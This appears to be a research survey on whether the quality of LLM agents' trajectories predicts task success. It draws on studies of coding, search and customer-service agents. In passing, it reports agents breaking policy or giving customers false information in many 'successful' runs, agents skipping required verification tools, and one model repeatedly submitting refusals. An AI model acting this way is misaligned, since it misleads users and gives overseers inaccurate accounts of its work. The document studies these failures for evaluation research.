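# Does a good process predict a good result in LLM agents? Trajectory audits and the revising of conclusions

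## What is a trajectory audit, and what could it mean for process to predict outcome?

An LLM agent is a large language model running in a loop: the model chooses an action, such as a web search or an edit to a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it gives a final answer. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools and loop. Each run leaves a log, called the trajectory, and a trajectory audit systematically examines such logs for signs of good or bad work. Some audits are meant to diagnose errors. The task in *SearchAuditor* (2026), for example, is to find the step where a failed search run went wrong, explain the error and prescribe a repair. Other audits grade the work, usually on the assumption that careful work and correct results go together. How closely they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends considerably on what "predict"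 means.

### What a trajectory records

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern that agents in much of this literature follow, in which a model alternates written reasoning, actions and observations. The paper's research agent had three actions: search for an encyclopedia page, look up a phrase within it, and finish with an answer. Here is an invented run of that kind on the question "When did the bridge that replaced the Karsholm ferry open?"

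| Step | Written reasoning | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the name of the bridge first. | Search "Karsholm ferry" | A local history page: the Sund Bridge replaced the ferry. The page dates the bridge to 1931. |
| 2 | Probably 1931. An engineering source could confirm it. | Search "Sund Bridge" | An engineering page: construction began in 1931, and the bridge opened in May 1934. |
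| 3 | 1931 was the start of construction, so the answer is 1934. | Finish with "1934" | None |

The trajectory is the full ordered record of the run: the written reasoning, the actions, the tool outputs and the final answer. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) represents it as a sequence τ = (s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁), and software can rebuild each step s from the event log without calling a model. Trajectories can be long. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute collected 6,390 from nine models on 71 cybersecurity tasks. Most had between 100 and 800 messages, and many exceeded 10,000 words.

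The record has gaps. Some models do not expose their reasoning, which is why *SearchAuditor* covers only open-weight models that do. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) point out in *Beyond Task Completion* that an ordinary log lists the agent's tool calls and their inputs, but not whether the agent accurately told the user what the tools returned. An auditor has to work that out by comparing one part of the log with another.

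A process trait is any measurable feature of the trajectory, such as the bridge run's two searches, two distinct sources and one check of a tentative answer. A process score is a number, produced by any method, that rates the quality of the trajectory. The outcome is the measured quality of the final output, which in this example is whether 1934 is right.

The run also contains a revision, meaning a change in the agent's stated hypothesis or answer, from 1931 to 1934. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) give a workable test for revisions, counting a hypothesis as an update of an earlier one only if it revises that one based on the steps in between. Rewording "1931" as "the early thirties" would not count, nor would a remark such as "I should double-check this" if the answer stayed the same. They call a run with no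 revision a "fixed belief trace" and class it as a breakdown in reasoning. That seems too harsh as a general rule, because an agent whose first hypothesis was correct and passed a fair test had nothing to revise.

### Two benchmarks that supply the outcomes

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real software issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the unfixed code, and succeeds if its change passes a set of hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 often-failed problems it audited, along with signs that leading models had been trained on some of the solutions. OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, the successor it had recommended, are also broken. Such flaws affect audits as well as leaderboards, because a bad test can mark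 a sound run as a failure.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) built *BrowseComp-Plus* for agents that do research. It has 830 hard questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. For each question, human annotators marked the documents that support the answer (6.1 on average) and those that contain it (2.9 on average). Researchers were still using the whole set in November 2026, for example in *CORE* (2026).

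### Four ways to score a trajectory

The easiest method is to count things. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, used eight automatic counters on agents that write software tests: file reads, searches, test runs, directory listings, malformed actions, distinct files read, the length of the submitted test, and whether the agent ever ran its own test. At the UK AI Security Institute, counting showed that one model had called its answer-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to enter refusals. A pass rate would have recorded those attempts as ordinary failures. But counting gives a pointless search the same weight as a decisive one.

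When a benchmark has labelled evidence, an auditor can compare the agent's search results with the labels. The usual measure is retrieval recall, the share of known relevant documents that the agent's searches returned. If the searches return four of six such documents, recall is 67%. Chen and colleagues report recall beside accuracy for each agent they tested. Labelling takes a lot of work (theirs took 14 student annotators more than 400 hours), and recall doesn't measure what the agent did with the documents it retrieved.

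Human annotators can read the steps themselves. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 trajectories, giving +1 to a correct step that advances the task, 0 to a neutral or exploratory one, and −1 to a wrong or harmful one. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. Two experts labelling independently agreed on 89.1% of steps. The obstacle is the time annotation takes. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), an annotator needed 25 to 50 hours for a single pass over 20 research trajectories.

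Most large studies therefore use an LLM judge, a second language model that scores the run against a written rubric. The rubric of Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawTrack*, covers four qualities of each turn, all on a scale from 0 to 1: goal alignment g, efficiency e, use of information i, and verification of results v. The score for a turn is

g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v).

A turn that is fully on target (g = 1), moderately efficient (e = 0.5), makes full use of what it found (i = 1) and checks nothing (v = 0) scores 0.6. The same turn pursuing an irrelevant goal scores 0, because g multiplies everything else. The designers chose the weights, and another team could defend different ones. Judges also make errors, and *trajectory-judge* (2026) examines whether they can detect faults that leave the final reply unchanged.

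### History: process supervision in mathematics

The contrast between process and outcome came to prominence in work on how to train models to reason. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used grade-school problems to compare outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, with process supervision, which covers each step. Final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% for models trained on final answers and 22.3% for models trained to imitate human solutions, but the quality of the reasoning differed. Among solutions with the right answer, 12.4% contained a wrong step in the best model trained purely on final answers, against 3.8% for the best process-based method. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder competition-style problems and far more data, with about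 800,000 human labels on individual steps. They trained models to pick the best of many sampled solutions, and here process supervision improved final answers too. The step-trained model solved 78.2% of the test problems and outperformed the outcome-trained model regardless of how many solutions were sampled. On recent science and mathematics exams, the step-trained model scored 72.9% and the outcome-trained model 63.8%.

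The question came up again with agents because their steps are harder to grade. A line of algebra is right or wrong, but a search that returns nothing may still have been sensible to try, which is why Fan and colleagues needed a neutral label. They add that an agent often cannot undo a mistake, such as sending an email or deleting a file. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes a common way to grade steps despite the difficulty, which is to estimate an action's value from the outcome of the run. This is awkward for an audit, because if a step counts as good because runs containing it tend to succeed, the grading method itself creates some of the link between process and outcome.

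The renewed interest also has a practical reason. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* that agents now work for hours or even days, and we can learn little from a success rate about how or why a run that long ended as it did.

### Four questions inside one

The phrase "process predicts outcome" can stand for any of four claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest:

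1. Does a process trait correlate with the outcome?
2. Does it add information once the outcome is visible?
3. Does changing the trait change the outcome?
4. Does the trait matter in itself, whatever the outcome?

**Correlation.** A judge might score six runs on a ten-point scale, giving the three successes 9, 7 and 4 and the three failures 6, 3 and 2. The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, and ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relation. With success coded as 1 and failure as 0, r is about 0.62. The other common measure, AUC, is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The success scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except the 4 against the 6, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

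Published figures are lower. Across 21 models, Wu and colleagues found a correlation of r = 0.466 between process quality and task success, so a linear fit accounts for about 22% of the variation. The five judges that Yan and colleagues compared had AUCs from 0.642 to 0.728, meaning they ranked a random success above a random failure about 64% to 73% of the time. Even an ideal score might fall short of 1, because an agent can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. *Divergent Paths* (2026) took finished runs by agents making medical diagnoses, kept the evidence each agent had gathered, and had the agent produce the final diagnosis again. The diagnosis usually stayed the same, but for weaker agents it changed in a substantial minority of runs, and the earlier steps cannot predict such random changes. A high correlation also would not show that a good process causes good results,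 since an easy task can produce both a tidy run and a right answer.

**Added information.** By the time anyone audits a run, they usually know whether the output passed its visible check and what the run cost. Yan and colleagues therefore define the incremental value of a process score S as

Δ(S) = m(E | T, C, S) − m(E | T, C),

where T is the visible result, C the cost, E a later consequence that neither the agent nor the judge could observe, and m a measure of how well the listed information predicts E. In their study the visible result was how an agent's test behaved on the buggy code. The hidden consequence was whether the test passed once the real fix was in place and went on failing after an unrelated change.

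A score can correlate well with E and still have no incremental value. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs produce good work, and that the visible check passes 45 of the good runs and 15 of the bad ones. A judge gives 8 to every run that passed the check and 3 to every run that failed it. The judge's AUC for good work is 0.80, counting ties as half, but anyone who already has the check's result learns nothing from the judge's score.

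To be useful, a process score must sometimes disagree with the visible outcome. *AgentLens* (2026), on coding agents, treats overall agreement with pass or fail as a sanity check and the mismatches as the source of the score's value. These mismatches include lucky passes, which are runs that get the right result through a poor process, and failed runs that stayed close to a known good solution. A mismatch alone proves little, because a low score on a passing run may be the scorer's mistake. Checking whether it is requires some further outcome.

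A trait such as run length can predict success without causing it. In transcripts from the UK AI Security Institute, runs of fewer than 100 messages tended to be successes. But the harness stopped each attempt as soon as the agent submitted the correct answer, so success kept the log short, and cutting off long runs early would not have solved any more tasks. Testing whether a trait affects success requires changing it and comparing results. Ríos-García and colleagues did a version of this by inserting part of an earlier run, successful or failed, into the history of a new attempt before the agent began. Researchers who train models on runs with high process scores are looking for the same kind of evidence.

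A good process can have value in itself, because it is sometimes part of what the user asked for. A bank that must check a company's identity before opening an account needs the check to happen, even if an agent could guess the result correctly. *One Step at a Time* (2026) gave agents written procedures to follow, and every model produced some correct answers without running the prescribed tools. In the "know your business" domain, these made up 31–49% of each model's correct answers. Cao and colleagues examined GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on simulated airline and retail customer service. They found that 27–78% of the successes the benchmark reported involved a violation, such as breaking a policy or giving the customer false information. Those violations would be just as serious if they were uncorrelated with task success.

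The appeal to trust is a prediction about the outcomes of other runs, though it can sound like a claim that good process matters whatever the outcome. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that when an agent reaches a correct answer while ignoring contrary evidence, its reliability on new problems is unknown. Wu and colleagues call lucky successes fragile and unlikely to hold up on repeated trials. One can test both claims by running the agent again.

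## How strongly do process scores go with outcomes, and does the link survive when task difficulty is held fixed?

Process scores and outcomes usually rise together, but the strength of the link depends on what is being compared. The link is strong between whole systems and moderate across a mixed pool of runs. Among runs that share a model and a harness, it is close to zero in the one study that reports it. For run length, the simplest process trait, the link changes direction when researchers compare runs on the same task.

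### Correlations across trials and across systems

ClawTrack, Wu and colleagues' benchmark, has 320 tasks in eight domains, including finance, law and travel. Agents work in a sandbox with mock services, such as a calendar, an email account and a shop, and attempt each task three times. Two graders assess every attempt separately. One compares the finished work with a reference solution. The other, Claude Opus 4.8, applies the four-part rubric to each turn, and the process score is the average over all turns.

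The correlation of 0.466 comes from more than 16,000 attempts by 21 models. Wu and colleagues also report a standardised difference of 0.945, meaning that the average process score was 0.945 standard deviations higher for successful attempts than for failed ones. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen success would have a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time, so the two groups overlap a lot.

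To check the judge, three professionals scored 50 turns from 25 tasks on the same rubric. Over the 200 scores, the judge's ratings correlated with the human average at 0.912, and 87% of the disagreements were no larger than one level of the scale. This is good evidence that the judge applies the rubric as people do, though 50 turns is a small sample. It doesn't show whether the rubric captures good work, because the annotators and the judge both used it. Claude Opus 4.8 also had the highest average process score of the 20 models in the main ranking, which might suggest favouritism. When Wu and colleagues had three other models grade the same trajectories, the four sets of scores correlated at 0.81 on average.

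Task difficulty is the larger worry. Average process scores were lower on hard tasks than on easy ones, with efficiency scores dropping by about 0.10 to 0.15 for the top models and 0.20 or more for weak ones. Models also fail more often on harder tasks, so difficulty alone would create part of the 0.466. Each model attempted each of its tasks three times, so Wu and colleagues could have compared passed and failed attempts by the same model at the same task, but they do not report this comparison.

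On the same benchmark, the correlation is much higher when scores are first averaged for each model. The published table lists a mean task score and a mean process score for 20 models on the 229 non-multimodal tasks, and those 20 pairs correlate at about 0.93. Averaging over hundreds of attempts removes the luck and the differences between tasks that obscure the relationship in individual runs. The remaining correlation mostly reflects that some models are better than others at nearly everything. But there are exceptions. Among the models whose steps Fan and colleagues had experts label, Qwen3-4B-Instruct had the lowest success rate but relatively accurate steps.

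*MiroEval* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.88 between process and outcome scores across 13 "deep research" systems, which search the web at length and then write a report. Its developers, the MiroMind team, tested the systems on 100 research questions. The outcome score averages one score for the quality of the writing and analysis and another for the share of factual claims that held up. Half of the process score rates the research itself on breadth, depth, refinement of earlier conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. The other half rates how well the findings in the trajectory match the report. The MiroMind team concludes that process quality reliably predicts overall outcome.

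With only 13 systems, the 95% interval for the correlation is wide, from roughly 0.64 to 0.96. The process score is also partly circular, because checking the trajectory against the report partly scores the report itself. This matters only moderately. On the published averages for text-only questions, the full process score correlates with the outcome at about 0.86, and the half that rates only the research correlates at about 0.78. Three of the 13 systems are MiroMind's own and score near the top on both process and outcome. Without them, the correlation for the full score is about 0.77.

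Combining the outcomes into one score also obscures some large differences. The research systems of Kimi and Manus had identical process scores of 64.2, but Kimi's reports scored 75.7 for quality and 65.4 for factual accuracy, while Manus's scored 55.4 and 72.6. A buyer couldn't tell from the process score that Kimi was weaker on accuracy and Manus on quality. None of these correlations measures the incremental value of a process score.

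### RigorBench: a link between harnesses but not within them

Madiraju and Madiraju (2026), in *RigorBench*, ran one model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, in four different harnesses, so that any correlation between process and outcome could not come from better models doing everything better. They collected about 410 runs on 100 coding tasks, some of them deliberately impossible or ambiguous. Their process score has seven parts: planning, verifying, recovering from errors, knowing when to stop, keeping the code working between steps, testing thoroughly, and exploring efficiently.

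| Harness | Process score | Outcome score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-Rigor | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Superpowers | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| Agent-Skills | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Baseline (a plain ReAct loop) | 0.40 | 0.64 |

Agent-Rigor leads on both process and outcome. But across individual runs within each harness, Madiraju and Madiraju found a correlation between the two of only 0.12 for Agent-Rigor and 0.05 for the baseline, and neither differed significantly from zero. With roughly 100 runs per harness, an observed correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true one from about −0.08 to 0.31. So there may be a weak link, but it is unlikely to be as strong as ClawTrack's.

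The difference between harnesses is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it depends on a single harness, Agent-Rigor. The other three have process scores within 0.02 of each other, and their outcomes, which range from 0.64 to 0.72, don't follow the order of their process scores. Madiraju and Madiraju disclose that they developed Agent-Rigor and acknowledge that its high process score is partly built in. The benchmark rewards a written planning document, and Agent-Rigor makes the agent write one. Planning alone accounts for 0.09 of its 0.13 lead over the baseline. Agent-Rigor may well produce better code, but with only one such harness in the sample, it's impossible to tell which of its features is responsible.

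Madiraju and Madiraju suggest that discipline prevents catastrophic failures in general, while task difficulty outweighs the smaller differences between runs. This explanation is plausible but untested. Their within-harness correlation holds the model and harness fixed but lets the task vary, and variation in difficulty can hide a real link as well as create a false one.

### How task difficulty reverses the link between length and failure

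*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) shows how much task difficulty can distort the link between a process trait and outcomes. It uses 9,374 trajectories from the public leaderboard of SWE-bench Verified, covering 19 agents built from 8 harnesses and 14 models. The strongest model was Claude Opus 4.5, which is well behind the best of December 2026. Nearly every agent attempted all 500 tasks. Of these tasks, 29 were solved by every agent, 55 by none, and the other 416 by some agents but not others.

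Earlier studies had found that failed runs take more steps, which fits the intuitive picture of an agent repeating itself without making progress. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined the number of steps first, comparing runs in two ways.

For all 19 agents, failed runs were longer than successful ones, by between 14% and 112%. Each agent was compared only with itself, so differences in skill between agents cannot explain the result. But task difficulty might, because the comparison did not hold the task fixed. Every agent took more steps on harder tasks, and agents fail more often on those tasks.

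**Same task, different agents.** For each contested task, they compared the average length of the runs that solved it with that of the runs that did not. The successful runs were longer, at 44.0 steps on average against 39.6, and this held on 263 of the 416 tasks (63%). Difficulty can't explain the gap, because both groups faced the same bug. It may instead reflect skill, since the agents that solved a given task were on the whole more capable and may tend to work longer.

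An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose a strong agent and a weak agent each attempt ten easy and ten hard tasks, and the length of a run depends only on the agent and the task's difficulty.

| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 30 steps per run, 9 of 10 solved | 60 steps per run, 5 of 10 solved |
| Weak agent | 20 steps per run, 6 of 10 solved | 50 steps per run, 1 of 10 solved |

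The average lengths are then:

| Comparison | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Strong agent, all tasks | 40.7 steps | 55.0 steps |
| Weak agent, all tasks | 24.3 steps | 40.8 steps |
| Easy tasks, both agents | 26.0 steps | 22.0 steps |
| Hard tasks, both agents | 58.3 steps | 53.6 steps |

Each agent's failed runs are longer than its successful ones, because most of its failures happen on hard tasks. When difficulty is held fixed, successful runs are longer, because the strong agent produces most of them and works longer on every task. But within any single cell of the first table, successful and failed runs have exactly the same length. Length has no effect on success in this example; the first correlation comes from task difficulty and the second from the difference between agents.

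To rule out both explanations, researchers need several runs by the same agent on the same task, some successful and some not. For search agents, a regression can similarly compare runs on the same question. Mehtiyev and Assunção had only one run per agent and task, so their data cannot show whether a longer run helps, hurts or makes no difference for a given agent facing a given bug. They advise against using length on its own as a warning sign of failure, which seems right.

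Run length depends partly on the rules for ending a run. Fan and colleagues also found that failed runs were longer in three of their four sets of tasks. The exception was a tool-calling set, where the harness ended the round as soon as the agent did anything other than call a tool, so failing runs stopped early.

The same problem affects software that predicts failure from a trajectory. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) cites an earlier predictor with an AUC of 0.941 on simulated telecom support and 0.799 on coding, and examines how much of such a score remains when successes and failures come from the same model and the same task. A predictor could score well mainly by recognising hard tasks, which would still help users avoid paying for runs that are likely to fail, but would not show that it can tell good work from bad.

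### Traits that separate strong agents from weak ones

The number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to what it does in them. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents with the same harness that tried to fix a one-line bug in Django, a web framework. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps, in which it reproduced the bug, made one edit, tested it and succeeded. GPT-4 took 36 steps, but it edited the code repeatedly, introduced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

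They then measured three habits in all 19 agents and compared them with the share of tasks each agent solved. The figures are rank correlations (ρ), which measure how well two orderings agree, on the same scale as r.

- **Reading before editing.** Agents that made their first edit later solved more tasks (ρ = 0.68).
- **Early patching.** Agents that spent more of their first ten steps on edits solved fewer (ρ = −0.78).
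- **Validation effort.** Agents that spent a larger share of their steps on testing solved more (ρ = 0.50).

The first two correlations are close to being one finding, since an agent that edits late has few early edits. All three are based on 19 agents, which are not fully independent because 12 of them use just two harnesses. The agent that validated most, in 39.3% of its steps, solved 79.2% of tasks, but the agent that validated least, in 0.1%, still solved 78.5%. Mehtiyev and Assunção take this to mean that a strong enough model can write correct patches without testing them. However, their software classified steps by matching patterns in the commands, so it may have missed some of that agent's tests.

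The more serious problem is that these habits may just be signs of a strong model. The weakest agents in the sample ran on older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which tended to start editing at once. Mehtiyev and Assunção's results suggest that the model is the main influence on both behaviour and success. The same model did nearly the same amount of validation in two harnesses (18.2 and 20.0 actions per run), although one had 350 characters of instructions and the other had 5,602. Pairs of agents with the same recent model had the same outcome on 85% to 93% of tasks, compared with 47% to 88% for pairs with the same harness but different models.

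The habits also hardly varied from task to task. Claude 3 Opus began editing immediately whether the fix was large or small, and Claude 4 Sonnet in the OpenHands harness waited until about the tenth step every time. This weakens one of the paper's recommendations, which is to monitor the first ten steps for premature patching and flag runs that are likely to fail. If an agent starts every run the same way, its first steps can't be used to predict which of its runs will succeed. The monitor would flag nearly all of a weak agent's runs and hardly any of a strong agent's, and the leaderboard already shows which agents are weak.

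### Twelve simple bugs that no agent fixed

Twelve of the 55 tasks that no agent solved looked easy. The reference solution to each changes at most ten lines in a single file, and human annotators estimated that an engineer would need less than an hour, or in four cases less than 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção read the trajectories of the best-performing agents on these tasks. In all twelve, the agent found the right file, and in ten it edited that file. Its fixes ran and passed its own tests.

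One of the bugs is in Matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution. When a user saved a figure and loaded it again, Matplotlib stored the doubled value and then doubled it again, so the resolution grew with every cycle. The reference solution takes three lines and restores the original value when the figure is saved. The best agent took 61 steps and understood the doubling correctly, but it tried to prevent it by editing four files that control the display, which was the wrong layer of the program to change.

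Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute ten of the twelve failures to poor judgement of this kind about where or how broadly to intervene. In another case the agent abandoned a correct fix midway, and in the last it lacked specialist knowledge of typesetting commands. They also compared the twelve tasks with 25 equally small ones that every agent solved, on 90 features. Only five features differed at the usual threshold of significance, and with 90 comparisons chance alone would produce four or five.

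Some of the twelve may also have gone unsolved because the tasks themselves are flawed. OpenAI's audit found many flawed tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and it is reasonable to suspect the ones that nobody solves. For one of the Django bugs, Mehtiyev and Assunção note that the bug report proposes a fix, while the reference solution is a redesign. An agent that follows the user's suggestion and fails a hidden test has not obviously done bad work.

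Either way, these runs would probably do well on a typical process rubric, because the agents searched, found the relevant code, made a plausible change and tested it. If Mehtiyev and Assunção are right, the agents lacked a sound idea of how the program fits together, and counts of searches, edits and tests do not measure that.

### Does checking the work go with success?

Auditors treat verification as a mark of good work more often than any other trait, but the evidence on it is mixed. Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as verification. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) counts only checks made after the agent produces its first complete candidate solution, and excludes the testing and debugging that lead up to it. Its labelling instructions also forbid using the final grade, so that knowing the result cannot influence the label.

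Of the four qualities scored on ClawTrack, goal alignment separated successful from failed attempts most and verification separated them least. The way the judge scored verification may be partly responsible. In a worked example from Wu and colleagues, the first five turns all received the default verification score of 0.5 and only the last received a real assessment, which averaging over turns then diluted. Verification scores were also low for nearly every model, on both easy and hard tasks.

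*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. Grounded theory is a social science method in which researchers derive their categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed list. Lu and colleagues automated it with language models. One model labels what happens in each trajectory, another groups the labels into categories, and a third merges these with the existing list until new trajectories add almost nothing to it. A final model describes how the categories relate to each other. Lu and colleagues applied this method to 2,000 trajectories each from web browsing, coding and customer service.

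In web browsing, successful and failed runs differed most in whether the agent made a substantive check between its last action and declaring the task complete. Lu and colleagues marked which categories of behavior appeared in each trajectory and fitted a regression in which positive coefficients are associated with failure. Clicking on visible buttons and links went with success (−2.59), while clicking and then finishing without verification went with failure (+3.28). In coding, writing a small script to reproduce the bug before fixing it went with success (−1.82), and sweeping workarounds went with failure (+4.10). In customer service, agents did better when they confirmed the customer's identity, records and consent before taking an irreversible action.

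These coefficients are exploratory, as Lu and colleagues say. The categories came from the same collections of trajectories as the regression, and the model that wrote the categories tagged each one with the outcomes of the runs it came from. The regression also mixes tasks of different difficulty. A stricter test used the categories to predict failure in held-out trajectories from only the first part of each run. Depending on the annotating model, the AUC was 0.71 to 0.81 for web browsing, 0.70 to 0.77 for coding and only about 0.6 for customer service. So the categories help predict failure in new runs, though this may be partly because they reflect which tasks are hard.

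Verification can also be a proxy for which model the agent uses. *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026) logged how often agents ran the program they had just written. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in every trial, GPT-5 in 53%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20% and Gemini Flash in none. If runs from all these models were pooled, a link between running the program and succeeding would partly reflect whatever else Sonnet does well.

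*CodeMidas* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, provides the cleanest comparison because it holds both the task and the model fixed. Among runs of the same training checkpoint on the same task, those in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.8 to 6.6). Neither task difficulty nor model strength can explain that gap. The link therefore survives, at a modest size, in a kind of comparison that the length data did not allow. Cause and effect could still run the other way, since an agent whose work is going well is more likely to reach the point where it has something to check.

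Whether an agent's own test passes adds surprisingly little information about the outcome. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents add features to a program in successive stages, and hidden tests grade each stage. Among runs at the same stage of the same task, 52.9% passed the hidden tests when the agent's last test of its own had passed, and 47.9% did when it had failed, a difference of five points over 161 groups. The result of the previous stage was far more informative. When the agent's own test had passed, the hidden tests passed 71.3% of the time if the previous stage had succeeded and 24.5% of the time if it had failed.

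*FeatureArc* gives two reasons. An agent can test the right requirement but write the wrong expected result, so the test confirms the agent's misunderstanding. And when a self-test fails, the agent usually dismisses it without checking whether the test was already failing before the change. The first problem was common enough in engineering simulations that *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) analyses 249 failed submissions to find out how the agents' own testing went wrong. Agents' tests also passed on their patches for the twelve bugs that no agent fixed. An audit that only counts tests would not detect these problems.

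### How much does a single step matter?

Auditors often want to know which step decided a run, as well as the run's overall score. A visible misstep does not necessarily decide the outcome, since successful runs often contain missteps too. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which studies agents that operate software through its graphical interface, finds that failed runs are less stable on average, but 51% of 1,294 successful runs also contained a detour or a repetitive loop.

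A detour seems to do less harm when the agent has more room to recover. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) measures how closely each run keeps to the set of tools that successful runs on a task have in common. Keeping to that set made more difference on shorter tasks (r = −0.25 between task length and the size of the effect) and on tasks that involve fewer tools (r = −0.30). The paper attributes this to long tasks giving an agent more chances to get back on course. Both correlations are weak, and because successful runs define the set, some link between keeping to it and succeeding may be built in. After an error, agents tried the same failed tool again about 47% of the time in both successful and failed runs, so this apparently bad practice did not predict the outcome.

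He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, argue that much of the confusion comes from treating three separate questions as one: what the agent will do next (the action level), how uncertain the result is (the task level), and whether a particular action changed the result (the step level). A method can do well on one and fail on another. They studied 499 runs in which a coding agent had to find the files relevant to a bug.

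The agent's next action was fairly predictable from its most recent tool output. When the agent turned to something it had not yet visited, a predictor that used only that output had the right target among its top three guesses 32.6% of the time, compared with 5.8% for a predictor based on dependencies between the project's files.

For the other two levels, He and colleagues restored runs to an intermediate point and let the agent continue from there eight times, for 190 points in 38 tasks. If the eight continuations end differently, the result was still open at that point. The task explained 64% of the variation in how open the result was, against about 20% expected by chance, while the position of the step and the type of tool explained almost nothing. They then estimated how much each of the 190 segments had changed the expected result. About 5% of the effects were significant at the conventional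 threshold, as expected by chance, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

Single steps may still matter. Eight continuations give only a coarse measurement, and in half of the segments all eight scored the same. Finding files is also a narrower task than repairing code, where one bad edit might do more damage. But even this limited evidence required 1,901 replayed continuations, so if an auditor names the decisive step after reading a log once, that claim is very hard to verify.

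He and colleagues also found that language models make such claims differently when they can see how the run continued. They gave the same judge the same instructions to name the step most to blame, first with the later steps hidden and then with the whole trajectory visible. With the whole trajectory visible, the judge chose a later step than before in 59 of 70 runs and an earlier step in only one, and the average shift was more than half the length of the trajectory. Two other judge models showed the same tendency.

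If a judge reads a whole run before scoring it, the ending can influence how it scores the earlier steps, and this hindsight can raise the correlation between process scores and outcomes. ClawTrack guards against this by showing its judge the conversation only up to the turn it is scoring.

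## Do more searching and more varied retrieval lead to better answers?

On questions with one short answer, varied searching shows little benefit in itself. Correct answers depend mainly on whether any search finds the documents that contain the evidence, and the agents that search longest are often failing. On tasks that ask for many separate facts, systems that take more steps score higher, but that evidence comes from comparing different models.

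### Why variety looks like a virtue

Varied retrieval is useful partly because independent sources can correct each other. In the invented bridge run, the agent found the page that corrected the date only after searching with different words. Repeating the first search would probably have returned the same page with the wrong date.

Variety should also help an agent recover from a poor first query. In *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), a benchmark in which agents look for papers that could inspire new research, the first search returned about two-thirds of the relevant papers that an agent ever saw. About half of the relevant papers never turned up in any search. In the runs that the study traced search by search, follow-up queries narrowed to a subtopic and missed papers outside it.

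Lu, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepDive*, built this belief into the training of a search agent. During training, the agent attempted each question many times and earned a reward that depended on the result. The designers subtracted a penalty for similar queries. They measured similarity by dividing the number of words two queries share by the number of distinct words in both, a quantity called Jaccard similarity. "Sund Bridge opening" and "Sund Bridge history" share two of four distinct words, so their similarity is 0.5. If S is the average similarity over all pairs of queries in a run, the reward is

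r − 0.1 × S,

where r is 1 for a correct and properly formatted run and 0 for any other. A correct run that kept repeating one query would earn 0.9, and a wrong run could earn at most 0, however varied its searches. The penalty therefore mostly ranks runs that have the same result.

With the penalty, the agent made about 14% fewer tool calls, and late in training its accuracy was about 20% higher on a sample of 266 questions. The agent answered only about 12% of those questions correctly, so if the 20% is a relative gain, as seems likely, the improvement is roughly two percentage points, or five questions. This is decent evidence that an agent can drop repeated searches without losing accuracy, but weak evidence that variety improves answers.

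### How researchers measure variety

The penalty in *DeepDive* depends only on the wording of the queries. Other measures look at the results.

| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Query overlap | Words that two queries share, or how close they are in meaning | Differently worded queries can return the same pages |
| Share of jumps | Queries that have little in common with the one before | A natural next step can count as a jump |
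| Distinct documents | Different documents returned over the whole run | Irrelevant documents count as much as relevant ones |
| Document novelty | The share of a search's results that the agent had not seen before | New documents can still be irrelevant |

Counting jumps can misclassify follow-up searches. In the bridge run, "Sund Bridge" shares no words with "Karsholm ferry", so it would count as a jump to a new angle, although the agent was only following up its first result.

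*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures on 14.44 million search requests that outside agents sent to a public research search service between June and December 2025. A language model sorted each change of query into one of four types, and the researchers reran the queries to measure how much the results overlapped.

| Change of query | Share of changes | Word overlap | Result overlap |
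|---|---|---|---|
| Moves to another aspect of the topic | 37% | 25% | 7% |
| Repeats or barely rewords | 32% | 82% | 78% |
| Narrows | 22% | 40% | 23% |
| Broadens | 9% | 45% | 23% |

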